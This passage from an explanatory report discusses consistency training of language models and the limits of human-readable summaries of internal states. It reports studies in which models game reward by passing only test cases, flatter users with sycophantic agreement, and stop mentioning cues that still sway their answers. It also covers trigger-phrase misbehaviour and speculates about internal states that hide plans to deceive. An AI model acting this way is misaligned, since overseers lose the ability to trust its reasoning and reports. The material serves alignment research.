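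More direct evidence shows that consistency training can make a model less open about what influences it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* reports an experiment that used BCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to ignore a misleading argument for a wrong answer. On new questions where a misleading cue still changed the model's answer, both models mentioned the cue much less often than before the training. Control training on prompts without any cue didn't have this effect, so the consistency loss was responsible.

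The rate-matching method, which bases the reward only on how often the model follows the cue, mostly avoided the problem. The one clear exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which less often mentioned the type of cue used in training.

The paper argues that ACT creates the same pressure, but measured it only for BCT. The argument is plausible, because ACT moves the model towards the states it would have if there were no cue to mention. A perfect match at every state that affects the answer would also remove the cue's influence, but with a partial match, the model could stop mentioning the cue while still following it.

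### Consistency with a bad starting point

A consistency loss copies the reference behaviour, whether it is good or bad. In a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Africa and Mani tested what this does to models that already misbehave. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 deliberately misaligned ones, each with one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking** means exploiting flaws in how someone scores a task, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases.
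- **Emergent misalignment** is broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- **Sycophancy** here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.
- **Spurious correlation** means relying on an irrelevant clue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions "ambiance", to predict its rating.

They then applied seven methods of consistency training. Five train a model on its own answers after selecting, filtering or revising them. The other two are BCT and ACT, and only ACT matches internal states. Across all the methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Spurious correlation was equally likely to rise or fall.

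The ACT and BCT results come from 20 runs per fault and method. The changes are in percentage points, and a negative number means less misbehaviour.

| Fault | ACT: runs that improved | ACT: average change | BCT: runs that improved | BCT: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% | −55.2 | 95% | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 30% | +9.5 | 70% | −13.2 |
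| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 | 35% | +10.0 |

Matching internal states produced the largest average drop in reward hacking but also the largest average rise in sycophancy, so it did not reliably protect against entrenching a fault. BCT's results on sycophancy were mixed enough that they could be due to chance.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, the KL divergence between their answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

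Some of the improvement may come simply from training models on their own answers. Doing this with ordinary, unselected answers reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and hardly changed sycophancy. But reward hacking fell by only 7 points on average, so this probably doesn't explain most of ACT's effect.

Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but barely changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Consistency training also had an unintended effect on safety, raising the average harmful compliance score on a standard set of harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs.

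Copying is useful when the reference behaviour is good. Gautam and colleagues worked with three models that misbehaved only when the system prompt contained a certain phrase from their earlier training. They used BCT to teach the models to answer as if the phrase were absent, and the misbehaviour nearly disappeared. It also became less common when the phrase was paraphrased. This remedy requires the trainer to know roughly what triggers the misbehaviour.

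Africa and Mani didn't test models that deceive people in pursuit of a goal, but they expect such deception to be coherent. If they are right, consistency training might strengthen it, as it did sycophancy. They recommend correcting coherent faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards. A trainer can also discard bad references, as Irpan and colleagues did for jailbreaks. This is harder with internal states, because a state that produces a harmless answer can also encode a plan to deceive.

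### What a human-sized summary leaves out

Even an honest summary with a perfect decoder can't match the original states if it leaves something out. For a state $h$ and a summary $z$, the lowest possible squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h-\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\big\|^2,$$

which measures how much the states still vary among inputs that have the same summary. In the example with 1,000 facts, this minimum is 800.

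The problem is worse when a model knows more than people do, because some of its knowledge may have no short description in human terms. A trainer could accept a looser match, but the model would then have less information whenever it continued from the summary.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar think little may be lost if a high-level description is enough for good predictions. It may be enough for some tasks, but their design depends on training videos that require better-than-human understanding to predict, and a description in human terms is most likely to not be enough for those.

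Cunningham suggested adding a few "free bits" to the text, which the model could use for whatever it can't put into words. He expected the model to fill them with the most important missing information. Researchers could then concentrate on interpreting these few bits and gradually turn them into concepts people understand. He preferred this to penalising thoughts that are hard to express, which he expected to reduce capability more and more. Chu and colleagues had similarly suggested adding an image channel to their maps, which would make hiding details unnecessary.

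However, the free bits make part of the summary unreadable, at least until researchers decode it. In the example, ten free bits would raise the FVE only from 0.20 to 0.21. Reaching 0.9 would take 700, and the summary would then contain more unreadable facts than readable ones. Training with a squared-error loss would also fill the bits with whatever reduces the error most, which may not be what matters most to people.

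Free bits could also undermine human corrections. Suppose a person edits the text to say that the diamond is gone, while one of the bits still signals that it is safe. Training on unedited summaries, where the text and the bits always agree, does not teach the decoder to follow the text when the two conflict.
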